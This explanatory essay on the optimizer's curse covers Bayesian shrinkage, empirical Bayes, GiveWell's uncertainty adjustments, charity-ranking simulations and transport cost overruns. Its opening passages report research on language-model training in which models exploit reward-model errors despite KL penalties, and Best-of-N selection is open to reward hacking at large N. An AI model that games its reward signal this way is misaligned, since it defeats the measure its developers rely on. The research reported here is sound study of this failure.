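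Developers often train a language model to produce high-scoring answers instead of selecting among finished ones. To keep the training from exploiting errors in the reward model, they penalize moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails to prevent the exploitation when scores are heavy-tailed, and their proof does not assume independence.

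In outline, the trained model gives a total probability of c/t to answers that score above t, which raises its average score by about c or more. The penalty is roughly (c/t) · ln(c / (t · P(score > t))), where P is the probability under the original model. If that probability falls like 1/t³, the penalty shrinks to zero as t grows, so the model can reach any average score with almost no penalty. If scores are normal, the logarithm grows like t²/2 and the penalty grows in proportion to t. The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. According to the paper, it is more likely that the score and the penalty would both keep growing.

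### Success by win rate and by average reward

Whether Best-of-N is a good method also depends on the measure of success. Audrey Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can fall short of the best achievable average true reward, assuming that the reward model's squared error is small on typical answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead studied win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than a fresh answer from the same language model, with ties counting as half. They assumed that the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly, and proved that Best-of-N is then optimal if N is well chosen.

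The two results are consistent because win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. Suppose an answer is better by 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and worse by 1,000 points in the remaining case. Its win rate is 99 percent, but it is about 9 points worse on average. Sriraman and Block show that a small ranking error can't guarantee a good average reward. They argue that win rate is still the more natural measure when people can only say which of two answers they prefer. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures differ by at most a constant factor. Huang and colleagues had already found that Best-of-N is optimal in that case for a well-chosen N.

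N must be well chosen under either measure. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a very high score. Such answers hardly affect a test of the reward model on typical pairs. A set of 10 candidates includes one only about 1 percent of the time, but a set of 1,000 includes at least one 63 percent of the time, and the program then picks it. Sriraman and Block find that plain Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking at large N, and they propose a modified version whose guaranteed win rate does not decline as N grows.

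## What does Bayesian shrinkage correct?

In the examples so far, the planner took every estimate at face value and picked the highest. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as noisy measurements and combining them with what the planner already knew, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". A distrustful manager might mark every proposal down by a fifth. Under Smith and Winkler's method, the markdown depends on how much such plans really differ and on how accurate each estimate is. The procedure has four steps:

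1. Choose a prior, which describes the true values the planner would expect before seeing any estimates.
2. Describe how accurate the estimates are, by giving the distribution of V for any true value θ.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate each plan's posterior mean, which is its average true value given all the estimates.
4. Rank the plans by posterior mean and choose the highest.

The prior covers all the plans jointly, so it can allow for plans that tend to be good or bad together.

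### The normal case

In the normal model from earlier, where true values have a standard deviation of τ and errors one of σ, a plan with estimate V is worth V · τ²/(τ² + σ²) on average if the prior mean is zero. That average is the plan's posterior mean. If the prior mean is μ instead, the same fraction applies to the distance from μ, which gives the formula for shrinkage:

posterior mean = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (V − μ)

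The planner keeps a fraction of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean, and the fraction is smaller when the estimate is noisier. If τ and σ are equal, it keeps half. This gives the right forecast in every row of the earlier table for that case, regardless of the number of candidates.

### Why choosing the highest posterior mean does no harm

Let θ̂ be a plan's posterior mean, and let c be the chosen plan, which has the highest θ̂. Its forecast is now θ̂(c), so the disappointment is θ̂(c) − θ(c).

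For any particular list of estimates, the chosen plan c is fixed, because the choice depends only on the estimates. Given those estimates, the true value of c averages θ̂(c), by the definition of a posterior mean. The disappointment therefore averages zero for every list, and so its overall expected value is also zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof in formulas. The proof holds for any number of candidates and does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

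Picking the plan with the highest posterior mean doesn't bring the optimizer's curse back. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since posterior means are just a new batch of estimates, but they are right on average in a different sense from raw estimates. A raw estimate is right on average over repeated analyses of one plan, whose true value stays the same, while a posterior mean is right on average over all the plans that could have produced the estimates the planner has.

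*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) shows that, in the normal case, the raw estimate is right on average only across repeated estimates of the same plan, and the posterior mean only across plans with the same estimate. Suppose the prior mean μ is 0, and the prior and the estimation error both have a standard deviation of 1. A plan truly worth 2 then gets raw estimates that average 2 and posterior means that average only 1, so shrinkage underrates it. But plans with an estimate of 2 are worth only 1 on average. The planner knows the estimate and not the true value when choosing, so it needs the average over plans with that estimate, which is the posterior mean.

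Ranking by posterior mean also leads to choices that are at least as good on average as ranking by raw estimate. The plan with the highest raw estimate can't have a higher posterior mean than the plan ranked first by posterior mean, and posterior means are the average true values given the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds this argument because Smith and Winkler do not make it explicitly. Similarly, a longer search can't make the choice worse on average, because the planner can ignore the extra candidates and chooses one only if its posterior mean is higher.

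All this assumes that the prior and the error model are right, meaning that the true values and the errors really come from the distributions the planner assumed. If the prior is very wide, with τ much larger than σ, the posterior means are almost identical to the raw estimates. This is consistent with the proof that posterior means don't disappoint, because when the prior is right, the plans differ so much that they are easy to tell apart, and the raw estimates need little correction. With ten candidates, σ = 1 and τ = 10, the raw winning estimate is only 0.15 too high on average. But a planner might choose τ = 10 merely because it knows little about the plans. If their true values have a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is 1.09 too high on average, and shrinkage with the wide prior reduces this only to 1.07.

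### When shrinkage changes the decision

If every plan has the same normal prior and an equally accurate estimate with normal error, shrinkage moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the prior mean. The ranking doesn't change, so the planner chooses the same plan and has the same regret, but the forecast of that plan's value changes.

The decision can change when some estimates are more accurate than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and the planner has two candidates:

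| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 10 |
| Fraction of the distance kept | 25/29 = 0.86 | 25/125 = 0.20 |
| Posterior mean | 9.3 | 6.8 |

A is the better choice, even though B has the higher estimate. B would be the better choice if its estimate were above 26.6, or if its estimate were the same but its error were below about 5.2. B still has about a 30 percent chance of being worth more, but the planner does better on average by choosing A.

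Shrinkage can also affect whether a plan goes ahead at all. If a firm launches only plans worth at least 8, it should reject B even if it has no other candidate, because B's posterior mean is only 6.8. B's original estimate of 14 would have easily cleared the threshold.

When errors are heavy-tailed, shrinkage can change the ranking even if every estimate is equally accurate. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the planner's choice from a million candidates had an estimate averaging about 140 but was worth only 0.03 on average. Direct calculation shows that the posterior mean in that example rises to a peak of about 1.0 at an estimate of about 3.3, then falls to 0.03 at an estimate of 140. A planner that knows the distributions of true values and errors will therefore treat an estimate of 140 as almost certainly an error and choose a plan with an estimate near 3.3. Its choice from a million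 candidates is then worth about 1.0, and searching further hardly helps but no longer does damage.

### Can a Bayesian planner ignore selection?

A plan with a given estimate has the same posterior mean whether the planner picked it in advance or because it came out on top. Many statisticians found this hard to accept, since classical methods require a correction whenever someone picks a result after looking at the data. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid defended the logic, writing that Bayesian conclusions already take all the data into account, so "the posterior distribution of any quantity is the same" however the analyst came to select it. But he also thought the result should make Bayesians suspicious of the convenient priors they usually choose.

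Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested the claim by simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, he gave ten drugs true effects with a variance of 1 and measured them with an error variance of 4. The formula implies that a drug's true effect should average one fifth of its measured effect. Senn examined a random drug in half the runs and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. The fraction was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, so a given measurement implied about the same true effect in both groups.

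Senn explains this by how much information the prior contains. In *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013), he drew samples of different sizes from a normal distribution, and even 1,000 draws gave only a fair picture of its shape. Someone who adopts a fully specified normal prior therefore claims to know as much as they would learn by measuring thousands of drugs almost perfectly, and noisy measurements of nine other drugs add nothing to that. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), he writes that priors that provide little information about a particular drug are still "infinitely informative about themselves".

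The other measurements do matter if the drugs belong to a class whose average effect is unknown. Suppose half of the variance in true effects comes from differences between classes and half from differences within a class, and a company tests ten drugs from one class. With the same error variance of 4, the highest measurement averages 3.26. A planner that uses only this measurement and keeps one fifth of it will forecast 0.65 on average, but the winner's true effect averages only 0.36. The ten drugs share a class average, so only differences within the class can make one better than another, and less of the winner's lead is real than the planner assumes. The planner can correct this by calculating the posterior mean from all ten measurements, using a prior that includes the class average.

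In another of Senn's cases, the prior mean is 0, the error variance is one half, one drug is measured at 3 and the others average 1. If the true effects are independent, the posterior mean for the drug measured at 3 is 2. If all drugs in the class have the same true effect, his formula gives 1.6 for a class of two, 1.27 for a class of five and 1.01 for a class of a hundred. Once the drug's own measurement and the average of the others are known, the fact that it measured highest doesn't change the estimate.

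Ignoring selection is also a mistake when the planner picks among several measurements of the same thing. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Micha Mandel and Yosef Rinott, who distinguish between experiments that each have a newly drawn true value and repeated experiments that share a single true value. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* discusses a setting that illustrates the difference, in which a drug company publishes only favorable trials.

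Suppose half of all drugs cure 80 percent of patients and the other half cure 20 percent. A company tests a drug on two patients and publishes only if both recover. If every trial uses a new drug, a published drug has a 94 percent probability of being one of the good ones, which is what Bayes' rule gives without any correction for selective publication. If the company instead repeats the trial on the same drug until both patients recover, every drug eventually gets a favorable trial. A reader who knows this learns nothing from the publication, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

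A planner makes the same mistake if it runs a noisy simulation of one plan ten times and reports only the best run. If the prior has mean 0 and the prior and noise both have standard deviation 1, the best run averages 1.54. If the planner halves that result, as it would a single estimate, its forecast is still 0.77 too high on average. The planner should use all ten runs or, if it has only the best one, use an error model that accounts for its being the best of ten.

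Statisticians have not fully settled whether Bayesian inference needs adjusting for selection. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), most Bayesians believed until recently that it does not, but the right approach is now less clear. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, questions the usual view for data that reach the analyst only if they fall within a known range. A planner that has every estimate for every candidate does not face that problem, but its conclusions still depend on its prior. In a 2013 comment accompanying Senn's article, Dawid warned that selection can make conclusions much more sensitive to the prior, especially when the planner selects by optimizing.

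### Learning the prior from the estimates

Ben-Haim asks where the planner is supposed to get these distributions. A long list of estimates provides part of the answer, because it contains information about the prior. In the normal model the estimates have variance τ² + σ², so a planner that knows σ can infer τ from their spread and use their average in place of μ. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes.

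The best-known version goes back to Willard James and Charles Stein, who published their estimator in 1961. Let V̄ be the average of the n estimates and S the sum of their squared distances from V̄. A common form of the estimator is:

adjusted estimate = V̄ + (1 − (n − 3)σ²/S) · (V − V̄)

This is the shrinkage formula with V̄ in place of μ and a fraction calculated from the data. In the normal model, S/(τ² + σ²) has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(n − 3). The factor n − 3 therefore makes (n − 3)σ²/S average exactly σ²/(τ² + σ²), the fraction of the distance that the planner should remove. If the calculated fraction exceeds 1, the planner sets the adjusted estimates equal to V̄.

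With four or more plans and independent normal errors of equal variance, the adjusted estimates have a smaller total squared error on average than the raw ones, whatever the true values are. This result requires no prior, but it covers the total error across all the plans, and the planner carries out only the top-ranked one. That plan's estimate may be shrunk too far if the plan is truly exceptional, or too little if it is an ordinary plan with a large favorable error.

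For example, if ten plans are all worth zero and σ is 1, the winning raw estimate is 1.54 too high on average. The James–Stein adjustment reduces this to 0.39. With a hundred such plans, it reduces the overstatement from 2.51 to about 0.16. A longer list makes the winning raw estimate more misleading, but it also gives the planner more information about how far to shrink the estimates.

Another commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates how uncertain the adjustment is for a short list. A player must choose one of ten boxes of gold coins. On nine of them, the label shows the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The tenth box has an accurate label of 50.

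The labels on the nine boxes have a standard deviation of 8.5, and the dice alone would produce 8.2, so most of the variation is probably error. The James–Stein formula lowers the label of 60 to 52, so that box still looks better than the tenth. A slightly different method, which estimates τ² by subtracting the dice variance from the variance of the labels, lowers it to 49, so the tenth box looks better. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes. Both methods removed most of the overstatement, but nine labels were too few to settle which box to choose.

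Hierarchical Bayes accounts for this uncertainty by giving μ and τ distributions of their own and averaging over the values that fit the data. Smith and Winkler suggest a prior of this kind, which shrinks the estimates toward a weighted average of the planner's prior mean and the average estimate. Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* that his paper with Rogard and Lu also used a hierarchical analysis.

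The amount of shrinkage can also vary from plan to plan. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model for experiments in which the prior variance combines a scale shared by all experiments with a local factor for each one. The local factors follow an inverse-gamma distribution, and averaging over them turns the normal prior into a heavier-tailed t-distribution. As a result, the model shrinks an outstanding result less than a normal prior would.

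To learn a prior in this way, the planner needs separate evidence of how accurate the estimates are, such as repeated measurements, because the variance of the estimates gives only the sum τ² + σ². If the planner assumes too small a σ, it will mistake errors for real differences and shrink too little. The plans must also be similar enough for one to be informative about another. A list that mixes routine repairs with speculative research would give a prior that suits neither.

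The planner also needs the estimates of the rejected plans. Suppose a department evaluates a hundred plans, with τ and σ both equal to 1 and a prior mean of 0, and sends only the ten highest estimates to head office. These ten are close together and far above average. If head office treats them as a complete list, it will usually conclude that the plans hardly differ and forecast about 2.4 for each, but the best-looking plan is worth only about 1.8 on average. With all hundred estimates, head office could work out that roughly half of each plan's lead over the average was error.

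## What can Bayesian shrinkage not correct?

Bayesian shrinkage cannot correct errors in the planner's assumptions. If the prior is too wide, much of the disappointment remains, as in the earlier example, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that planners' priors are usually too wide. A planner can also misjudge how accurate its estimates are, and this mistake does more harm the longer the planner searches.

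### When the planner underrates its errors

In the normal model with τ and σ both equal to 1 and a prior mean of zero, a planner should keep half of each estimate. If it assumes an error standard deviation of only 0.5, it keeps 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The chosen plan is still worth half of its estimate on average, so the forecast is too high by 0.3 times the winning estimate. The winning estimate grows with the number of candidates, so the overstatement does too. The last three columns of the table give the average overstatement.

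| Assumed σ (true value 1) | Fraction kept | 10 plans | 1,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 1 | 1.09 | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.65 | −1.38 | −2.06 |

A planner that assumes half the true error leaves 60 percent of the disappointment in place, however many plans it compares. If it assumes twice the true error, its forecasts are too low by the same amount, and it will also reject plans that were worth carrying out.

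Learning the prior from the estimates makes the first of these mistakes worse. The estimates have a variance of 2. A planner that attributes only 0.25 of this to error concludes that the true values have a variance of 1.75, and keeps 0.875 of each estimate instead of 0.8. With a million plans, the overstatement is then 2.58.

A planner can easily underestimate its errors. For example, it might run its simulation of a plan a hundred times and take the variation between runs as the error. That variation includes the randomness inside the simulation, but it does not include the error from a wrong assumption, which affects all hundred runs alike.

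### A simulated charity ranking

If some estimates are much noisier than others, misjudging the errors can change the choice as well as the forecast. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator that ranks 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator typically overestimated its top charity by about 50 lives, or 25 percent. The formula for the normal model gives 46.

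In a second version, 15 of the 30 charities are "speculative" and the other 15 are "grounded". The true effects of both groups come from the same distribution, but the errors in the speculative charities' estimates are four times as large. An evaluator that takes the estimates at face value picks a speculative charity 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. It would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities.

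Shrinkage corrected this problem almost completely. With the correct spreads, the evaluator keeps 0.8 of a grounded estimate and 0.2 of a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. The evaluator then chose a grounded charity about 90 percent of the time, and chose the better of the two leading candidates 75 percent of the time, up from about 30 percent. By direct calculation, the chosen charity saves an average of 89 lives with raw estimates, 157 with corrected estimates, and 155 if the evaluator considers only grounded charities. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from no longer trusting the speculative estimates too much.

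The evaluator in the simulation knows both spreads. If the evaluator believed that the speculative errors had a standard deviation of 100, half the true figure, it would halve each speculative estimate and pick a speculative charity about 69 percent of the time. The average would fall to roughly 120 lives.

titotal doubts that real evaluators can find these numbers. To learn the spread of errors, they would need records of predicted and actual effects, but such records mostly exist where the uncertainty was small to begin with. Errors that several charities share would make the standard correction too strong. So would extra scrutiny of the leading candidates, because second looks will already have caught some of the lucky errors. The difficulty is greatest for subjects with hardly any data, such as the probability of human extinction, to which titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk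 estimates 50,000 times too high?*, extends the analysis.

Shrinkage can fail too when it assumes the wrong distribution of true effects. In March the blogger reran the simulation with true effects that did not follow a normal distribution. Skewing them to the right made little difference. But as the tails grew heavier, the overestimate shrank until the estimates of the top charity were about right, because the best charity was by then so far ahead that ordinary errors could not obscure its lead. An evaluator that still applied the normal formula would make the estimate less accurate. With a shrinkage factor of 0.2, it would forecast 200 lives for a charity that saves 1,000, when the uncorrected estimate would have been close.

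### A bias that every plan shares

Comparing the plans with each other can't reveal a bias that raises every estimate equally, as with the developer's rent forecast. How much of that bias remains after shrinkage depends on where the prior came from. Suppose the forecasters add 2 to every estimate, and τ and σ both equal 1. A planner with a fixed prior mean of 0 keeps half of each estimate and half of the bias, so its forecast for the chosen plan is 1 too high. If the planner instead uses the average estimate as its prior mean, the prior also moves up by 2, and the forecast is too high by the full 2. Learning the prior from a long list of estimates protects the planner against a wrong guess about how good the plans are, but shrinkage then no longer reduces a shared bias.

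With a fixed prior, a planner can at least notice when estimates are unexpectedly high. If the planner expected the plans to average 0 and a hundred estimates average 2, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the planner needs other evidence to tell whether the plans are unusually good or the forecasters unusually optimistic.

Forecasters' pessimism works against the optimizer's curse, but it has to be large to cancel it. The blogger tested this in March with 30 speculative charities. To make the forecast for the top charity correct, the evaluators had to underrate the charities by about 350 lives on average, although the best one saved only about 200, and they underestimated roughly 95 percent of them. The required pessimism also grows with the number of charities. For 1,000 charities it would be about 580 lives, by direct calculation, whereas the correct shrinkage factor is 0.2 for any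 number.

### Failures that the model leaves out

GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities to donors, ranks programs largely by cost-effectiveness. One of the harder programs to assess is deworming, the treatment of children for parasitic worms. The case for it rests mainly on follow-ups to a single study, which found that treated children earned about 10 percent more as adults. If a planner set σ from the study's confidence interval, it would account only for the luck involved in which children received the treatment, and not for the possibility that the result fails to carry over to today's programs, where most children have far fewer worms than those in the study did.

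In GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the researcher Adam Salisbury calls this kind of problem structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model represents the program correctly. He concedes that GiveWell's adjustments can't address it. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly recalculates the result with randomly drawn inputs, can't address it either, because it varies only the inputs in the model.

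A planner can try to allow for the unknown by assuming a larger σ, but doing this for every plan lowers all the forecasts without changing the ranking. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 3 only because the model omits a cost of 2, and a sound plan has an estimate of 2. The flawed plan stays in first place for any σ that the two plans share. To reverse the order, the planner would have to assign a larger σ to the flawed plan, which requires some suspicion of what is wrong with it. Omitted costs also make estimates too high, so a wider error distribution centered on zero does not describe them.

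GiveWell adjusts individual inputs by judgment. It keeps 13 percent of the measured effect of deworming on income and 74 percent of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, but it takes the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. Salisbury argues that researchers have better intuitions about a plausible rise in income than about a plausible cost-effectiveness figure. He also admits that GiveWell can't tell whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it almost never observes the true values.

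Noah Haber, a winner of a contest for criticism of GiveWell, proposed ranking programs by a low percentile of their simulated cost-effectiveness, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied that this would correct its figures twice. That is right if the adjusted inputs are posterior means. Two programs that each save 10 lives on average, with standard deviations of 2 and 10, have 20th percentiles of 8.3 and 1.6 under a normal distribution. Haber's rule would rate the first about five times as highly as the second, even though their average benefit is the same.

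titotal also warns against adding a formal correction on top of the deworming discount, but suspects that GiveWell still favors uncertain programs, because it seems to examine each one separately and ignore the selection among them. Since posterior means need no separate correction for selection, the suspicion is justified only if GiveWell's adjustments for the weaker evidence are too small, and nobody has the data to settle that.

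### Can a planner always find a prior?

Chris Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly running its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the website Coverage Critic, he accepts the Bayesian correction for organizations with many past estimates and precisely measured results. But he argues that it is unworkable for most decisions in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort where they do the most good. Few charitable programs have rigorous measurements of their impact, and many of the causes are new.

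He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple procedure that needs something people don't have, in this case the prior. If a planner knew the distribution of true values, the correction would be easy, but for poorly understood options, finding that distribution is as hard as the original problem.

People who lack data often choose a prior in one of two ways, and Chris Smith rejects both as general methods. The first is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. This works for finding a friend who is one block away in an unknown direction, but it works badly for guessing a vitamin's benefits at three times a dose whose benefits are known, where asking an expert would be better. The second is to rely on intuition, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky recommended. Karnofsky thought evaluators could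 rarely make the Bayesian adjustment with an explicit formula. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, and he concludes that Karnofsky was giving ordinary critical thinking a mathematical name.

He calls the numbers from such guesses "hazy probabilities". He first guessed a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, then 1 in 100, before settling on 1 in 1,000. A planner that multiplies many numbers like these and picks the largest product will often pick one based on guesses that happened to be high.

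Several readers replied that nobody can avoid having a prior. They argued that anyone who funds one program over another acts as if some set of beliefs made it the better choice, and that it is better to state those beliefs so others can check them. On this view, even a hazy probability has a definite meaning, which is the odds at which someone would accept a bet. The hazier the probability, the more readily new evidence would change it.

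This reply is strong against anyone who would leave the estimates alone, because taking an estimate at face value amounts to having an extremely wide prior, which is usually harder to defend than a rough guess. It is weaker as a defense of the correction, because the prior implied by a planner's choices may still be wrong, and only an accurate prior removes the disappointment.

Another reader used coins to show the difference, and the example can be given numbers. Suppose a planner flips each of a hundred fair coins ten times and wants the coin that will land heads most often. The planner's prior treats every long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. On average, the best-looking coin lands heads 8.75 times out of ten, and the planner's posterior mean for it is 81 percent, against a true value of 50. If the planner could instead choose a coin known to land heads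 75 percent of the time, it would reject that coin about two times in three, because it would prefer any fair coin that showed nine or ten heads. With only one fair coin to flip, it would make this mistake about one time in a hundred.

A defender of the Bayesian method objected that the example relies on knowledge the planner lacks, so the planner's reasoning contains no mistake. The objection is correct, but the planner's client loses just as much. With a hundred coins, the planner can discover that its prior is wrong. Under this prior, each number of heads from zero to ten should appear on about nine coins. In fact about 25 coins will show exactly five heads, which is good evidence that the coins are much more alike than the planner assumed. Someone who compares a handful of unfamiliar causes has no large set of similar results to check a prior against.

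With few options, the decision can depend on the prior. In the earlier example with two plans, B had the higher estimate, but A was the better choice under a prior with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. If the prior's standard deviation is above about 10.8, B is better, and two estimates are too few to determine which prior is right. One reader suggested averaging over all the priors that seem reasonable. Another pointed out that there are several reasonable ways to average, and that these may favor different plans. The dispute matters less when every prior that anyone would defend leads to the same choice. Here, for example, all priors with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation below about 10.8 favor A.

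Gut feelings also contain errors, so picking the option that feels best brings the same curse, and the difficulty of finding a prior is no reason to prefer informal judgment. titotal thinks switching to gut feelings would make the curse worse. Chris Smith agreed in the discussion that informal thinking does not remove the problem. He offered no formula, and GiveWell's staff said they had looked for a quantitative adjustment and found none promising. Smith's objection holds for novel, one-off choices, but it is much weaker for a planner with thousands of similar candidates and a record of how earlier ones turned out.

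### Computed averages are estimates too

The proof that choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean does not lead to disappointment on average applies only when the posterior means are exact. In the normal model, a formula gives them exactly. For more complicated models, a computer program usually estimates each one by averaging random draws of possible true values from the posterior distribution. These estimates have errors of their own, so a planner that picks the highest estimate will favor plans whose draws came out high.

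The effect is small if the program draws enough values for each plan, but a longer search on a fixed computing budget leaves fewer draws per plan. The table assumes a budget of a million draws, with τ and σ both equal to 1 and a correct prior.

| Number of plans | Draws per plan | Forecast for the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.00 |
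| 10,000 | 100 | 2.74 | 2.71 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.25 | 2.96 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

The widest search does worse than a search of a tenth as many plans, and half of its forecast is error, as if the planner had never applied Bayes' rule. A planner that knows how noisy its draws are could shrink the computed averages a second time, which would correct the forecast in the last row from 4.86 to 2.43. But it would still choose a worse plan than if it had compared fewer plans more carefully.

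The planner can estimate the noise in random draws from how much they vary. But if the program saves time by simplifying the model, for instance by ignoring how two risks interact, more draws only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

### A correct forecast of a poor choice

Even a planner with the right distributions and unlimited computing power will still have regret, because its estimates do not contain enough information to identify the best plan. In the simulation with 30 speculative charities, the highest direct estimate averages 457 lives saved. Shrinkage corrects the forecast to 91, which is what the chosen charity saves on average, but the best charity on the list saves an average of 204. The difference of 113 lives is the regret, and it is the same before and after the correction.

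Choosing by posterior mean already makes the best use of the estimates, so only new information could reduce the regret. The blogger calculated that, in this simulation, an evaluator with $100 million to give away should be willing to spend up to $53 million of it to cut the standard deviation of its errors from 200 lives to 50.

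## How much disappointment does selection cause in real projects and experiments?

In titotal's simulations every true value is known, so the disappointment is easy to calculate. In real decisions nobody learns what the rejected options were worth, and optimism, deceit and changes of plan can cause disappointment as well as selection. The longest debate over how to separate these causes is about road and railway projects.

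### Cost overruns on public works

Large transport projects tend to cost more and deliver smaller benefits than planned, as the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have documented. They blame optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. In 2009 Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would be split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

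Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that this holds for the full list of candidate projects but not for the ones that go ahead. In their model, forecasts are right on average, but a project is more likely to be approved the higher its forecast payoff, so the approved projects fall short of their forecasts on average. This happens even if decision makers don't strictly follow the ranking, as long as the forecasts have any influence on their choices.

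Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect using 461 road and rail investments that were candidates for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to produce forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When both kinds of error had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than forecast, and their benefits were overstated by about as much. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both figures rose to around 30 percent. They also tested stricter selection by copying the list until it had 4,610 entries and funding one in ten. In that test, a standard deviation of 40 percent produced an average cost overrun of almost 40 percent.

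A review of 21 studies of real projects found average overruns between 0 and 50 percent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. But this depends on the size of the errors in the estimates, which nobody has measured across all the candidates. Rejected projects never get built, and the errors on completed projects come from a sample that selection has already skewed. Eliasson and Fosgerau claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

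For selection to cause disappointment, forecasts must also influence decisions, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Some studies of Swedish and Norwegian road planning in the 1990s found that benefit-cost ratios had little or no effect on which projects went ahead, though later studies did find an effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that costs by themselves almost always matter because money is short, and that planners drop many ideas based on rough figures before anyone publishes a forecast. This early screening is hard to check, but it means that even a project with no visible alternatives may have been chosen over others.

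### Telling selection from misrepresentation

As with wishful forecasting, the rejected projects would give the clearest evidence. Nobody builds them, but an independent team could estimate every candidate's cost again without seeing the first estimates. Suppose the first estimates are right on average across Sweden's 461 projects, and the 100 chosen ones turn out to cost 20 percent more than estimated. The other 361 must cost about 5.5 percent less than estimated. If promoters had deliberately lowered every estimate, the second estimates would tend to be higher for both groups.

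Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs data only from completed projects. A poor project needs a large favorable forecast error to win approval, which an excellent one does not. So among approved projects, the overstatement should fall as the actual payoff rises, provided that the forecast is the payoff plus independent noise. If promoters inflated every forecast by the same amount and nobody used the forecasts to select projects, the overstatement would be the same at every payoff.

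This test is weaker than it looks because the same downward slope could have other causes. Promoters of poor projects have the most to hide, so misrepresentation could produce it. Bad luck during construction could too, because it both lowers a project's actual payoff and increases its shortfall.

Selection should cause larger overruns where a smaller share of candidates gets funded, but promoters also have more reason to exaggerate there, so comparing overruns across such contests doesn't cleanly separate the two causes either. Comparing forecasters would be more informative. If promoters' estimates were further off than equally noisy estimates by engineers with nothing to gain, selection could not explain the difference.

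### When the costs rise

In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed 292 Swedish investments from their first appearance in a national plan, adjusting for rising construction prices. Most of the cost increase came early. Projects that moved from the early to the late planning stage between one plan and the next became 28 percent more expensive on average. Costs rose by only about 7 percent between the final go-ahead and completion.

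The timing of the overruns fits selection well. The government effectively chooses a project when it first enters the plan, which is when the estimates are roughest. Later reviews could remove it, but a new plan usually drops a few projects at most, and often none. The estimates at the go-ahead stage therefore have almost no effect on which projects get built, and they turn out to be nearly right. But early misrepresentation and additions to a project's scope would also show up during planning, so the timing doesn't settle the dispute. The pattern may not be universal either, since a study of Italian projects found large overruns during construction instead.

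The increases were also very uneven. The most common change in a project's estimated cost between first entry and readiness to build was around zero, and a minority of projects with huge increases pulled up the average. That counts against the idea that planners routinely understated every estimate, but we can't tell from these figures whether the huge increases came from a few serious mistakes or a few serious deceptions.

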